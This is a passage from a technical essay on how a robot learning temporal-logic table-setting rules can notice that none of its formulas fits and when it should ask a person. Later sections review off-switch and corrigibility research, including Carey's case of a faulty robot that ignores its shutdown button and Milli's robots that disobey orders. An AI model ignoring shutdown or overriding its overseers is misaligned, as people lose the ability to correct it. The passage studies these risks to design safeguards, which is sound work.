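The three middle grammars lead to the same plan, which the person rejects. Going from 13 candidates to 19 makes almost no difference, because the added formulas still can't express "plate or fork before bowl". A designer should therefore add "or", "next" or response rules to the grammar, as well as allowing more clauses of the same kind.

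The smallest grammar is the most restrictive, yet it gives a safe plan. Its best plan has only a 0.25 probability of acceptance, which suggests that something is wrong. The plan chosen with the middle grammars scores 0.94, so there is no such sign of a problem.

The result also depends on the occasion. Without the extra steps at the cupboard, the robot puts the bowl last under each of the four larger grammars and chooses a demonstrated order under the smallest, so every plan is acceptable and the test finds no problem. Scoring the plans the robot didn't choose would still reveal one, because the grammars differ on whether the bowl may go first.

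Agreement between the plans doesn't prove that any of the grammars contains the person's rule. All the grammars may lack the same operator, or the robot may have learned the same habit from the same demonstrations under each grammar. The grammars also share their propositions, so the test can't detect a missing rule about the robot's grip if no proposition describes the grip.

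## How can the robot notice during a task that none of its formulas fits?

A designer can compare grammars before the robot starts work, but during a task the robot has only its own trace, the demonstrations so far, and the person's verdicts and objections. Several tests can use this evidence to reveal a missing rule, but they detect different kinds of misfit, and most depend on an assumption about how the person behaves.

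### What a runtime monitor checks

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace step by step and reports whether the steps so far determine if a formula holds. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* analyses a monitor that returns "true" if every continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "undetermined" otherwise. For tasks that end, *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) splits the undetermined case in two, according to whether the formula would hold if the task stopped now.

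Suppose the robot puts the bowl down first. The monitor for "plate before bowl" returns "false" at that step, while the monitor for "no ordering constraint" returns "true", as it does on every trace. A monitor checks the trace against its formula, not whether the formula matches the person's rule, so a robot with the wrong formula can get "true" throughout a run that the person rejects.

Monitors can still help if the robot compares their output with the person's reactions. A person who stops the robot as it puts down the bowl is acting as if the rule has already been broken, which fits only the candidates whose monitors return "false" at that step. Nine of the 19 candidates in the example do, so this objection alone doesn't show that the person's rule is missing from the list. If no monitor returned "false", the robot would have evidence before the task ended that none of its formulas fits.

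### Verdicts that no candidate fits

The simplest test is to count the candidate formulas that agree with every verdict the person has given so far. If none is left and every verdict was correct, the person's rule isn't among the candidates.

In the plate, fork and bowl example, three verdicts are enough to show that no candidate formula fits. Suppose the person accepts plate, bowl, fork and also fork, bowl, plate. Each order is the reverse of the other, so one of them violates any formula that requires one object to come before another. That leaves only "no ordering constraint", which is ruled out once the person rejects a run that starts with the bowl. Without that rejection, the test doesn't detect the misfit in any of the 20 demonstrations, because they all satisfy "no ordering constraint".

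If the robot's update tolerates noise, the resulting probabilities do not show the contradiction. Suppose the person demonstrates each acceptable order once and then rejects the order bowl, plate, fork. The probability of "no ordering constraint" falls from 0.45 to 0.03, while "plate before bowl" and "fork before bowl" each rise from 0.22 to 0.42. The robot divides most of its belief between two rules that each forbid an order the person has demonstrated. To notice this, it has to keep the original verdicts and count the contradictions separately.

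*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the consistency test to millions of formulas. The learner lists the formulas up to a given size, discards those that conflict with a verdict, and reports failure if none fits. To choose a question, it takes two of the remaining formulas and finds a trace that only one of them accepts.

Such questions narrow the list quickly, but they can never empty it, because any answer the person gives agrees with one of the two formulas. After the two reversed orders above, the learner would have only "no ordering constraint" left and, with nothing to compare it to, would stop without asking about the bowl. To notice that the person's rule is missing from the list, a robot also has to try traces on which all its remaining candidates agree.

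One of their experiments nearly tests misspecification directly. A simulated person, who never mislabelled a trace, gave misleading hints about the target formula. The learner searched only formulas that matched the hint, and widened the search only if none fitted the verdicts. Misleading hints about the type of requirement led to a wrong formula in 26 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces and 37 of 80 runs in simulated environments. More specific misleading hints did so in 42 of 100 runs. All of these wrong formulas agreed with every verdict, so nothing triggered a wider search.

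Roy and Huang also checked finished formulas on fresh random traces. If a formula agrees with the person on all 60 traces, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most 5% of traces drawn the same way. They tested this method on formulas from a learner that had stopped its comparisons too early, with the right formula still on its list. On unrestricted traces, 60 checks exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, where random actions produced the traces, 300 checks exposed only 21 of 135 wrong formulas.

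The formulas whose errors went undetected were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. But a robot doesn't choose its runs at random, so if a wrong formula allows a shortcut that the person forbids, the planner may choose that rare run every time. The error in the bowl example is easier to detect, because eight random orders would include at least one bowl-first run with a probability of 0.96. However, the robot has to break the person's rule to learn from such a run.

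The consistency test also relies on accurate traces. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) allow for sensor faults by considering nearby versions of each trace, which differ in a few truth values, and requiring the formula to fit at least one of them. In their evaluation, this recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. But in the bowl example, changing one value would hide the misfit. If the trace for fork, bowl, plate were changed so that the plate arrived with the bowl, "plate before bowl" would fit all four accepted orders and the rejected one.

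### Comparing the list with a catch-all hypothesis

The robot can also track how well its whole list predicts the demonstrations. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the demonstrations D, averaged over the candidates:

m(D) = Σ P(φ) P(D | φ),

where P(φ) is the prior. Bayes' rule divides by this number, and most methods then discard it.

This test needs a proper probability for every order instead of the clause-counting weights. For "no ordering constraint", the natural choice is 1/6 each.

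A low marginal likelihood means little by itself, since any particular sequence of 20 orders has probability (1/6)²⁰ under "no ordering constraint", even if that formula is right. The robot needs something to compare it with, such as a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed formulas is right. The designer has to choose the probability the catch-all gives each order. If it gives all six orders equal probability, it makes the same predictions as "no ordering constraint", so no observations can raise its probability relative to that formula's.

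A better catch-all learns from the frequencies. If c of the first n demonstrations used a certain order, it gives that order a probability of (c + 1)/(n + 6) of coming next. Suppose the person cycles through the four acceptable orders and the catch-all starts with a probability of 5%, with "no ordering constraint" as its only rival:

| Demonstrations | Likelihood of the catch-all, relative to "no ordering constraint" | Probability of the catch-all |
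|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 0.24 |
| 28 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 2,325 | 0.99 |

The catch-all starts behind because it has to learn which orders the person uses. If the person used all six orders equally often, it would stay behind, by about 80 to 1 after 24 demonstrations. If the person's actual rule were on the list and gave equal probability to the four orders it accepts, that rule would lead the catch-all by about 570 to 1 after 20 demonstrations.

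Eight pieces of tableware can be placed in 40,320 orders, so almost every demonstration would use a new one. A catch-all for that task would have to predict something simpler, such as which piece the person places first.

### Checking what the belief predicts

A posterior predictive check compares the real demonstrations with simulated ones. In the bowl example, it could work like this:

1. Draw a formula from the belief.
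2. Simulate 20 demonstrations by a person who follows that formula and chooses at random among the orders it allows.
3. Count how many start with the bowl.
4. Repeat this many times, and find how often the count is as low as in the real demonstrations.

The real count is zero, which has a probability of (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003, under "no ordering constraint".

The full check is much less sensitive, giving about 0.06, because after 20 demonstrations the belief still gives 6% to "plate before bowl" and "fork before bowl" together, which both predict that the bowl never goes first. Each conflicts with five of the demonstrations, but a count of bowl-first runs doesn't show this. The robot should therefore check each probable candidate separately, using a count that could reveal its violations. For "plate before bowl", that count is five violations in 20, which has a probability of about 0.003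 if the person slips 5% of the time.

The robot also has to choose what to count. Suppose it checks all nine combinations of an object and a position, such as "fork last". The probability that at least one never occurs in 20 random orders is still below 0.003, so the robot would still notice the bowl's pattern. But detecting a missing rule about the timing of the placements, for example, would require a different count.

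Habits are a bigger problem. In 67 of the 71 table-setting demonstrations, for example, the fork went down before the spoon. If the true formula made both orders equally likely, the probability of a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would be below 10⁻¹⁵, so the check would have rejected the right formula. A failed check shows that the formula and the assumption about how people choose can't both be right, but not which is wrong.

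### Checking after every demonstration

A robot that repeats an ordinary significance test after each demonstration will raise too many false alarms. Suppose the person chooses among all six orders at random, and the robot tests at the 5% level whether the bowl goes first too rarely. Over the first 20 demonstrations, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%, and it approaches certainty if the robot keeps checking. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) identifies this as the central obstacle to using p-values when the decision to stop depends on the data.

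E-values let the robot check as often as it likes while limiting its chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. The gambler starts with 1 and reinvests everything after each demonstration. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the winnings ever reach 1/α is at most α if the hypothesis is true. If the robot raises an alarm when the winnings reach 20, its chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%.

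The ratio of two likelihoods works as a bet, provided that the alternative predicts each demonstration before seeing it, as the frequency-learning catch-all does. If the catch-all could choose its frequencies after seeing a single demonstration, the ratio would favour it by 6 to 1 whatever the person did. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves more generally that methods that predict one step at a time give valid sequential tests, while methods designed to minimise the loss over a whole sequence generally don't.

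How quickly the alarm comes depends on the bet. If the person again cycles through the four acceptable orders, bets against "no ordering constraint" reach 20 at these points:

| Bet | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| the bowl never goes first | 8 |
| equal stakes on nine bets, one for each object and position | 13 |
| the frequency-learning catch-all | 25 |

The most specific bet wins fastest, but the designer has to choose it in advance, and it loses everything if the person puts the bowl first even once. Winning also takes more demonstrations when the task is longer. With eight pieces in random order, a particular piece goes first only an eighth of the time, so a bettor who learns how often it goes first would need 53 demonstrations that all start with another piece.

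To test the whole list, the robot needs a separate bet against each candidate and should raise an alarm only when every bet has reached the threshold. If the person slips 5% of the time, the frequency-learning bet against "plate before bowl" is at about 39 after 20 demonstrations, while the bet against "no ordering constraint" is at 5.9.

The same method can test the robot's forecasts of the person's verdicts. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses it to test whether forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a 94% chance happen about 94% of the time. After 20 demonstrations, the robot gives a bowl-first run a 0.94 chance of acceptance. If the person rejects such a run, a gambler who thought either verdict equally likely multiplies their stake by 8.5. But the rejection shifts the robot's belief, so it gives a second rejection a chance of about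 two thirds, and the gambler loses a quarter of the winnings if that happens. According to the paper, multiplying the results isn't valid for forecasts more than one step ahead. The same would apply to a robot that hears the verdicts several runs late.

Some sequential tests make no assumption about how often the person uses each order. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) tests only for exchangeability, meaning that the observations are equally probable in any sequence. Conformal martingales also test exchangeability, by ranking how unusual each new observation is among those so far. Such a test could detect that the person starts setting the table differently when guests arrive. It would miss the bowl rule, because a person who never puts the bowl first behaves the same way from the first demonstration to the last.

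### Inferring the person's goal and the robot's confidence together

Bobu and colleagues take a different approach in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They study cost functions, not formulas. A movement x costs θᵀΦ(x), where Φ lists measurable features, such as closeness to a laptop, and θ says how much each one matters to the person. The person chooses a movement with probability

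P(x | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β θᵀΦ(x)).

If β is 0, the person moves at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best movement under θ. Robots usually treat β as a fixed number, but Bobu and colleagues infer it by keeping a joint belief over β and θ. If some θ makes the person's movement look sensible, a high β fits best for that θ. If the movement looks poor under every θ, a low β fits best for all of them. The robot can therefore raise an alarm when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1 because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise give the same predictions.

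Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 versions of θ, which combined efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The four cases gave different results:

- People kept the cup away from the laptop, which was a listed feature. Ten of the 12 demonstrations individually led to high confidence in the right θ. With all 12 together, the best β fell from 100 for a good single demonstration to about 1, because two people came too close to the laptop.
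- People kept the cup away from their own body, which was not a listed feature. The belief spread over every θ at low values of β, as it should.
- People did the same from another starting position, where some of their movements also avoided the laptop. One such demonstration made the robot confident that they cared about the laptop. Confidence was low again with all 12 demonstrations, though the laptop still had a slight lead.
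- People kept the cup close to the table, which was a listed feature. They lowered it gradually, while the cheapest movement lowered it at once. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, but all 12 together identified the right θ.

When a person pushes the arm during a task, the joint belief takes too long to compute, so Bobu and colleagues use an approximation. A push u changes the planned path and therefore its features. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the features in the same way. If the person used much more force than that, they probably wanted to change something else. The likelihood of β is proportional to

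β^(k/2) e^(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of components in a push and λ is the cost of effort. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its known features explain the push, and scales its update of θ by that probability, so it learns normally from a push those features explain and hardly at all otherwise. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers told another 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. The β̂ estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

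In a user study, 12 participants then corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature the robot didn't know. On those two, the arm's final path was closer to the desired one than with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and its weights varied less during learning (p = 0.0025). On the other two, neither measure differed significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

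The method keeps the robot from learning something false, but it can't identify the missing feature. In the 2018 version of the work, Bobu, Dragan and colleagues say that a robot should ideally do this too, but that a single correction provides very little data for it.

### Replacing β with a violation rate

The same model works for formulas if a trace costs 0 when it satisfies the formula and 1 when it violates it. Suppose a formula accepts a of the possible traces and rejects v of them, and the person violates it at a rate q. Then

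β = ln( v(1 − q) / (a q) ).

Inferring β for a formula therefore means inferring how often the person breaks it. In the 20 demonstrations, the person breaks "plate before bowl" a quarter of the time, which gives a β of ln 3, or about 1.1. "Bowl last" gets about 0.7, and no other candidate that constrains the order gets more than 1.1. If the person's own rule were listed, it would have no violations and an unlimited β. Low values for every ordering rule are therefore a sign that none of the formulas fits, and the robot can detect this without any rejected runs.

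"No ordering constraint" is the exception. It can't be violated, so every β gives the same predictions, and these match the predictions of any other formula with β = 0. If the designer counts this formula as a good explanation, the robot never detects that none of its formulas fits. If not, the robot raises a false alarm for people who don't care about the order. Fixing the length of θ at 1 causes the same kind of false alarm, because it leaves no θ for a person who cares about none of the features.

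The violation rate is more informative when the person also judges the robot's own runs. Suppose the person also rejects the order bowl, plate, fork five times. Every candidate then disagrees with at least five of the 25 labels. The consistency test can be adapted to allow for slips. If the person mislabels 5% of runs, the right formula has a probability of only about 0.007 of disagreeing with five or more labels.

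Other parts of the method don't carry over. A push can be slightly or very inefficient, so one push gives a graded estimate of β. A trace only satisfies or violates a formula, so the robot needs many traces to estimate how often the person satisfies it. Calculating u* also relies on features that vary smoothly with the force of a push, but a formula's truth value doesn't.

### Telling a missing rule from a slip

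Bobu and colleagues think their method's biggest limitation is that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise. The risk grows with the range of hypotheses, because one of them may fit almost anything the person does. Reducing this risk requires more data and more varied data. Their method also can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose their movements.

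Formulas have the same problem. If the person judged all six orders equally often, "plate before bowl" would conflict with only one verdict in six. A designer who expects people to make occasional mistakes might accept that much conflict.

The robot can look for a pattern in the disagreements. All five demonstrations that violate "plate before bowl" use the same order: fork, bowl, plate. If these were slips and the three forbidden orders were equally likely, the probability of all five matching would be 1/81. This evidence is weaker if the person tends to make the same slip each time.

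If a person accepts a trace once and rejects the same trace another time, they have made a mistake, changed their mind, or noticed something the trace leaves out, such as the robot's grip on the glass. In the last case, their verdicts may correlate with a detail in the raw recordings.

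## When should the robot stop and leave the decision to a person?

A robot that suspects the person's rule is missing from the formulas it considers can still carry out its plan, and the person may be happy with the result. It can also defer by asking a person or handing over the decision. Questions take up the person's time, so a robot that asks about every object isn't much use. Whether the robot should defer depends on how bad a rejected result would be, how much time a question would take, and how reliable the robot's estimate of its own success is.

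### A threshold for asking

Suppose an acceptable result is worth 1 and a rejected one loses L. If the person would accept the plan with probability p, acting is worth on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

Asking costs c, and the result is then acceptable with probability h, which is below 1 because people and robots can misunderstand each other. Asking is therefore worth h(1 + L) − L − c, and the robot should act without asking only if

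p ≥ h − c/(1 + L).

With L = 9, c = 0.5 and h = 0.98, the threshold is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. If the loss from a rejected result, L, is 1 instead, the threshold falls to 0.73, and if L is 99, it rises to 0.975. When L is very large, the threshold is close to h, so the robot should ask whenever the person is more likely than the robot to get it right.

In the plate, fork and bowl example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.94 after 20 demonstrations that a forbidden bowl-first order is acceptable. If the planner proposes such an order because the bowl is at the front of the cupboard, the plan passes the check and the robot breaks the rule without asking.

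The estimate of 0.94 depends on one of the listed formulas being right. A designer can allow for the possibility that none is right by adding a catch-all hypothesis with probability w, under which the person accepts the plan with probability a. The estimate then becomes (1 − w)p + wa, where p is the original estimate. With w = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the estimate for the bowl-first order falls to about 0.90, so the robot asks. The estimate for an order with the bowl last falls from 1.00 to 0.95, so the robot still acts.

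The result depends heavily on these two numbers:

| Weight of the catch-all | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | asks about bowl first only | acts on both | acts on both |
| 0.1 | asks about both | asks about bowl first only | asks about bowl first only |
| 0.2 | asks about both | asks about both | asks about bowl first only |

With a = 0.5, the robot asks about bowl first but not bowl last only if the catch-all's weight is between about 0.025 and 0.14. The catch-all that learned from frequencies in the previous section had a weight of 0.24 by this point, so the robot would ask about every order.

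A single value of a also fails when the person wants a mug or a glass but not both. The robot's belief gives "mug and glass" a probability of 1.00 and "mug only" 0.90. With w = 0.1 and a = 0.5, these become 0.95 and 0.86, so the robot asks about "mug only", which the person would accept, and goes ahead with "mug and glass", which they always reject.

The designer could instead make *a* depend on whether the person has demonstrated the trace, with 0.95 for demonstrated traces and 0.2 for all others. The robot then acts on all four demonstrated orders and asks about both bowl-first orders. It also asks before putting out both a mug and a glass, which now scores 0.92. It still asks unnecessarily about the mug alone (0.90), but that does less harm than setting a table the person rejects. This change also requires someone to choose a third number.

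The threshold compares one plan with asking, but the robot may have a better plan. With the original catch-all, putting the bowl last is worth 0.50, asking is worth 0.30, and putting the bowl first is worth −0.03. A robot that compares all three puts the bowl last without asking, unless the extra steps at the cupboard lower that plan's value by more than about 0.2.

If the robot can reuse one answer for N dinners and would otherwise get no feedback, the threshold becomes h − c/(N(1 + L)). For ten dinners the threshold is 0.975, so the robot would ask about the bowl-first order even without a catch-all.

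### Asking before it is too late

The robot should also ask the person before taking any step that would falsify a reasonably probable candidate formula, because a temporal formula that has progressed to "false" stays false.

Putting the bowl down first would falsify "plate before bowl" and "fork before bowl". Putting the plate down first falsifies only candidates that the demonstrations have already made very improbable, so the robot can start with the plate and postpone the question. In this case it never needs an answer, because placing the plate already satisfies the person's rule. Ending the task is also irreversible. The robot can still satisfy "eventually the bowl" while it can continue, but not once it has finished without placing the bowl.

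This precaution covers only the rules on the list. In the mug and glass example, every candidate either requires something to appear or requires nothing, so no placement can falsify any of them. After putting out a mug, the robot has no reason to pause before adding the glass, even though adding it breaks the person's rule.

A designer can add triggers that don't depend on the formulas. The robot could ask a person before irreversible actions such as cutting, pouring or throwing something away. It could also ask at the first step where its trace departs from every demonstration, which would catch both the early bowl and the second drinking vessel. But with eight pieces of tableware, most new runs would depart from the demonstrations within a few placements, so the robot would ask often.

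### Deadlines and places to wait

Waiting for an answer can break a rule. If the person wants the bowl placed in the step right after the plate, the robot needs to ask about the bowl before it places the plate, because waiting for an answer afterward would use up that step.

A robot using the three-part template can't represent this danger because the template lacks "next". As long as nothing else in the room changes, a pause is harmless under every candidate formula.

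If waiting has a probability d of making the result unacceptable, the threshold falls to h(1 − d) − c/(1 + L). With d = 0.1 and the same costs as before, it is about 0.83. The bowl-first order scores 0.90 with the original catch-all, so the robot would now act instead of asking. A tight deadline makes it reasonable to act on a belief that the robot would otherwise check with a person, but it doesn't make that belief more accurate.

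The robot also needs to be in a state where waiting is acceptable before it stops to ask. Suppose the person doesn't want the fridge left open for two steps in a row, or G(FridgeOpen → X ¬FridgeOpen). A robot that opens the fridge and then asks which milk to take out will break the rule unless it closes the door first. A robot halfway through pouring hot soup may have no acceptable way to continue or to stop.

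The planner therefore has to decide in advance when the robot should ask. Before each step that might need permission, it can look for a later state where the robot could wait without violating any probable candidate formula, and from which it could still satisfy those candidates if the answer came late. If no such state exists, the robot should ask before it starts. The chosen waiting place may still break a rule that isn't among the candidates. For example, if no proposition describes a doorway, the robot might wait there even though the person wants it kept clear.

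### Does uncertainty give a robot a reason to defer?

With the threshold, whether the robot defers depends on its own belief. Researchers who study whether AI systems would let people switch them off disagree about how reliable a basis that is.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with three options. It can take an action whose utility to the human is U, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U but the robot doesn't. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting beats the better of the other two options by

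Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. For the bowl-first order with L = 9, U is 1 with probability 0.94 and −9 with probability 0.06, so Δ is about 0.53. The robot waits for permission even without a catch-all, because in this game asking carries no penalty and the human makes no mistakes.

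For the mug and glass, the robot's belief rules out rejection by the human, so Δ is 0. The robot is therefore indifferent between waiting and acting, and any chance that the human will wrongly object makes it prefer to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a robot certain of U only if the human is rational.

"The Off-Switch Game" also models a person who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means more mistakes. With U = 1 and β = 1, this person stops a good action 27% of the time, so a robot that is certain of U = 1 expects to lose 0.27 by waiting for the person's decision. Acting without waiting can be right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot with the wrong list of formulas could also discount an adult's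 objection to the second vessel as a mistake.

Later work generalises the game, but the robot's choice still depends on its belief. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their belief, in a setting where the agent's model assigns positive reward to some states that people consider catastrophic. The "mug and glass" option is a mild case of the same mismatch.

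### Obedience when the model leaves something out

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The human's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot estimates the weights from the orders. If the robot's model is right and the human sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot sometimes disobeys and gets more reward on average than one that always obeys.

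Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong set of features. Each robot had ten possible actions, the true reward used ten features, and the weights and feature values came from normal distributions. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should, and could earn less reward than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it would with the right model, but in the long run it still reached the greatest possible advantage over blind obedience. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

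For temporal formulas, this advice holds only if the additions include the missing kind of rule, as the comparison of grammars showed. Whether the robot obeys also depends on how its belief is wrong. If it is almost certain of "bowl last", it would treat an instruction to put the bowl second as the person's mistake and might disobey it. It would follow any instruction about order if it were almost certain that the order doesn't matter, but it wouldn't ask for one.

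Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it estimates the weights as if that were the only order it had seen. With the right features, the maximum-likelihood estimate should nearly always make that order the best choice. If it often doesn't, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In the simulation, a robot with this check earned more than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were. The check would miss the bowl rule, because "no ordering constraint" is consistent with any order the person gives.

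In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a wrong model can leave a robot with no reason to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models a robot that serves a human while learning their reward function. In one of Carey's games, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the human knows which. In a tenth of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ.

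The risky action then looks better to the robot for either value of θ, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of games, the error occurs when θ = 1 and the human loses 50. That lowers the average by 2.5, and the human can't gain more than 2 in any game, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to respond to it.

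Hard-coding the robot's response to the button helps. The human can order the safe action and then shutdown, which yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But this protection is lost if the robot can take a route where the button isn't available. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down, so the human gains nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

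Carey also shows that the check proposed by Milli and colleagues fails when the robot can't tell two actions apart. Suppose the human always chooses the better one, but the robot represents both as the same action. The robot predicts every choice correctly, passes the check, and then always performs the worse action. A robot with no proposition for touching the rim of a glass has the same problem.

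The mug and glass example supports Carey's side of the dispute, because two accurate demonstrations and an ordinary list of formulas are enough to leave the robot with no reason to ask, even without a programming error. The off-switch argument still works for ordinary uncertainty, where the robot's belief includes some probability that the person would object. A designer who wants to protect against a missing rule needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on that belief.

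Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. For a household robot, the module could include the fixed triggers described above. It would also need a way to stop the robot safely, because switching off does not always have the value of 0 that the off-switch game assigns it. A robot that stops with a pan on a hot stove may do more damage than one that finishes cooking.

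### Guarantees that rely on a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers a set of models of the world, plans for the worst of them, and can hand control to a mentor at any step. The paper proves that, with enough pessimism, the agent has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero over time. The proof requires an assumption about the agent's class of models, so it doesn't apply to an arbitrary set of models that lacks the true one.

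Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They show that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, their algorithm can ask less and less often while its expected shortfall against the mentor approaches zero. They also assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. For a robot setting a table, "similar" would have to reflect what the person cares about. If the robot doesn't distinguish holding a glass by the rim from holding it by the base, it would wrongly treat permission for one as permission for the other.

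### Calibrating when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that relies on an assumption about the data instead of the assumption about the model. It uses tasks with known answers to set how many options the robot should keep open on a new task.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it in a system called KnowNo. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
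2. The language model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold set on the calibration tasks.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

In the basic version, with 400 calibration tasks and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 60th-lowest score given to a correct option. For a new task from the same distribution, the correct option then has at least an 85% chance of meeting the threshold, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. For tasks with several steps, the method uses the lowest score given to any correct step in the sequence. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

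Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the instructions. A mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, where some instructions were ambiguous or potentially unsafe. One instruction, for example, was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was both a plastic and a metal one. For comparison, a simpler method added options in order of confidence until their total passed a fixed level, which Ren and colleagues tuned to match KnowNo's planning success:

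| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| sorting food | simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, all trials |
| sorting food | never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| kitchen | simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
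| kitchen | never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking for help improved the results considerably, but the robots needed it in most trials. The completion rate in the kitchen was also below the target, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can execute it.

KnowNo's fifth option works like a catch-all hypothesis. If it passes the threshold along with another option, the person can supply an action the robot never proposed. But if the language model assigns high confidence to a single wrong option, the robot acts without asking.

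*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to temporal formulas. The system translates an instruction such as "Never pick up crate 8" into LTL one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it samples ten answers from a language model and uses their frequencies as confidence scores. If several answers pass the threshold, it keeps only those that a second language model also supports, and if several still remain, it asks the user to choose. If the correct answer isn't among the options offered, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

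The main experiment used 1,000 instructions for delivery and transport robots. Each of ten rounds drew 200 for calibration and 20 for testing. Sundarsingh and colleagues then kept the calibration tasks but tested the system on unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring a map:

| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Formulas needing help | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing help |
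|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 99% target, the share of wrong formulas rose from under 1% to 15.5% on unfamiliar tasks, but the share that needed the user's help rose only from 4% to 6%. Most of the new errors occurred because the correct answer was missing from the options of one or both models. A robot needs to avoid this failure, in which mistakes increase far more than requests for help, when the person's rule is not among the formulas it considers.

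The second model saves the user a lot of work on familiar tasks. Without it, 30% to 37% of formulas needed help, and accuracy was similar. Newer language models have since overtaken those used in both studies (GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 for the translations), so the success rates may not apply to current systems, but the assumptions behind the guarantees don't depend on which language model is used.

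### What the calibration has to contain

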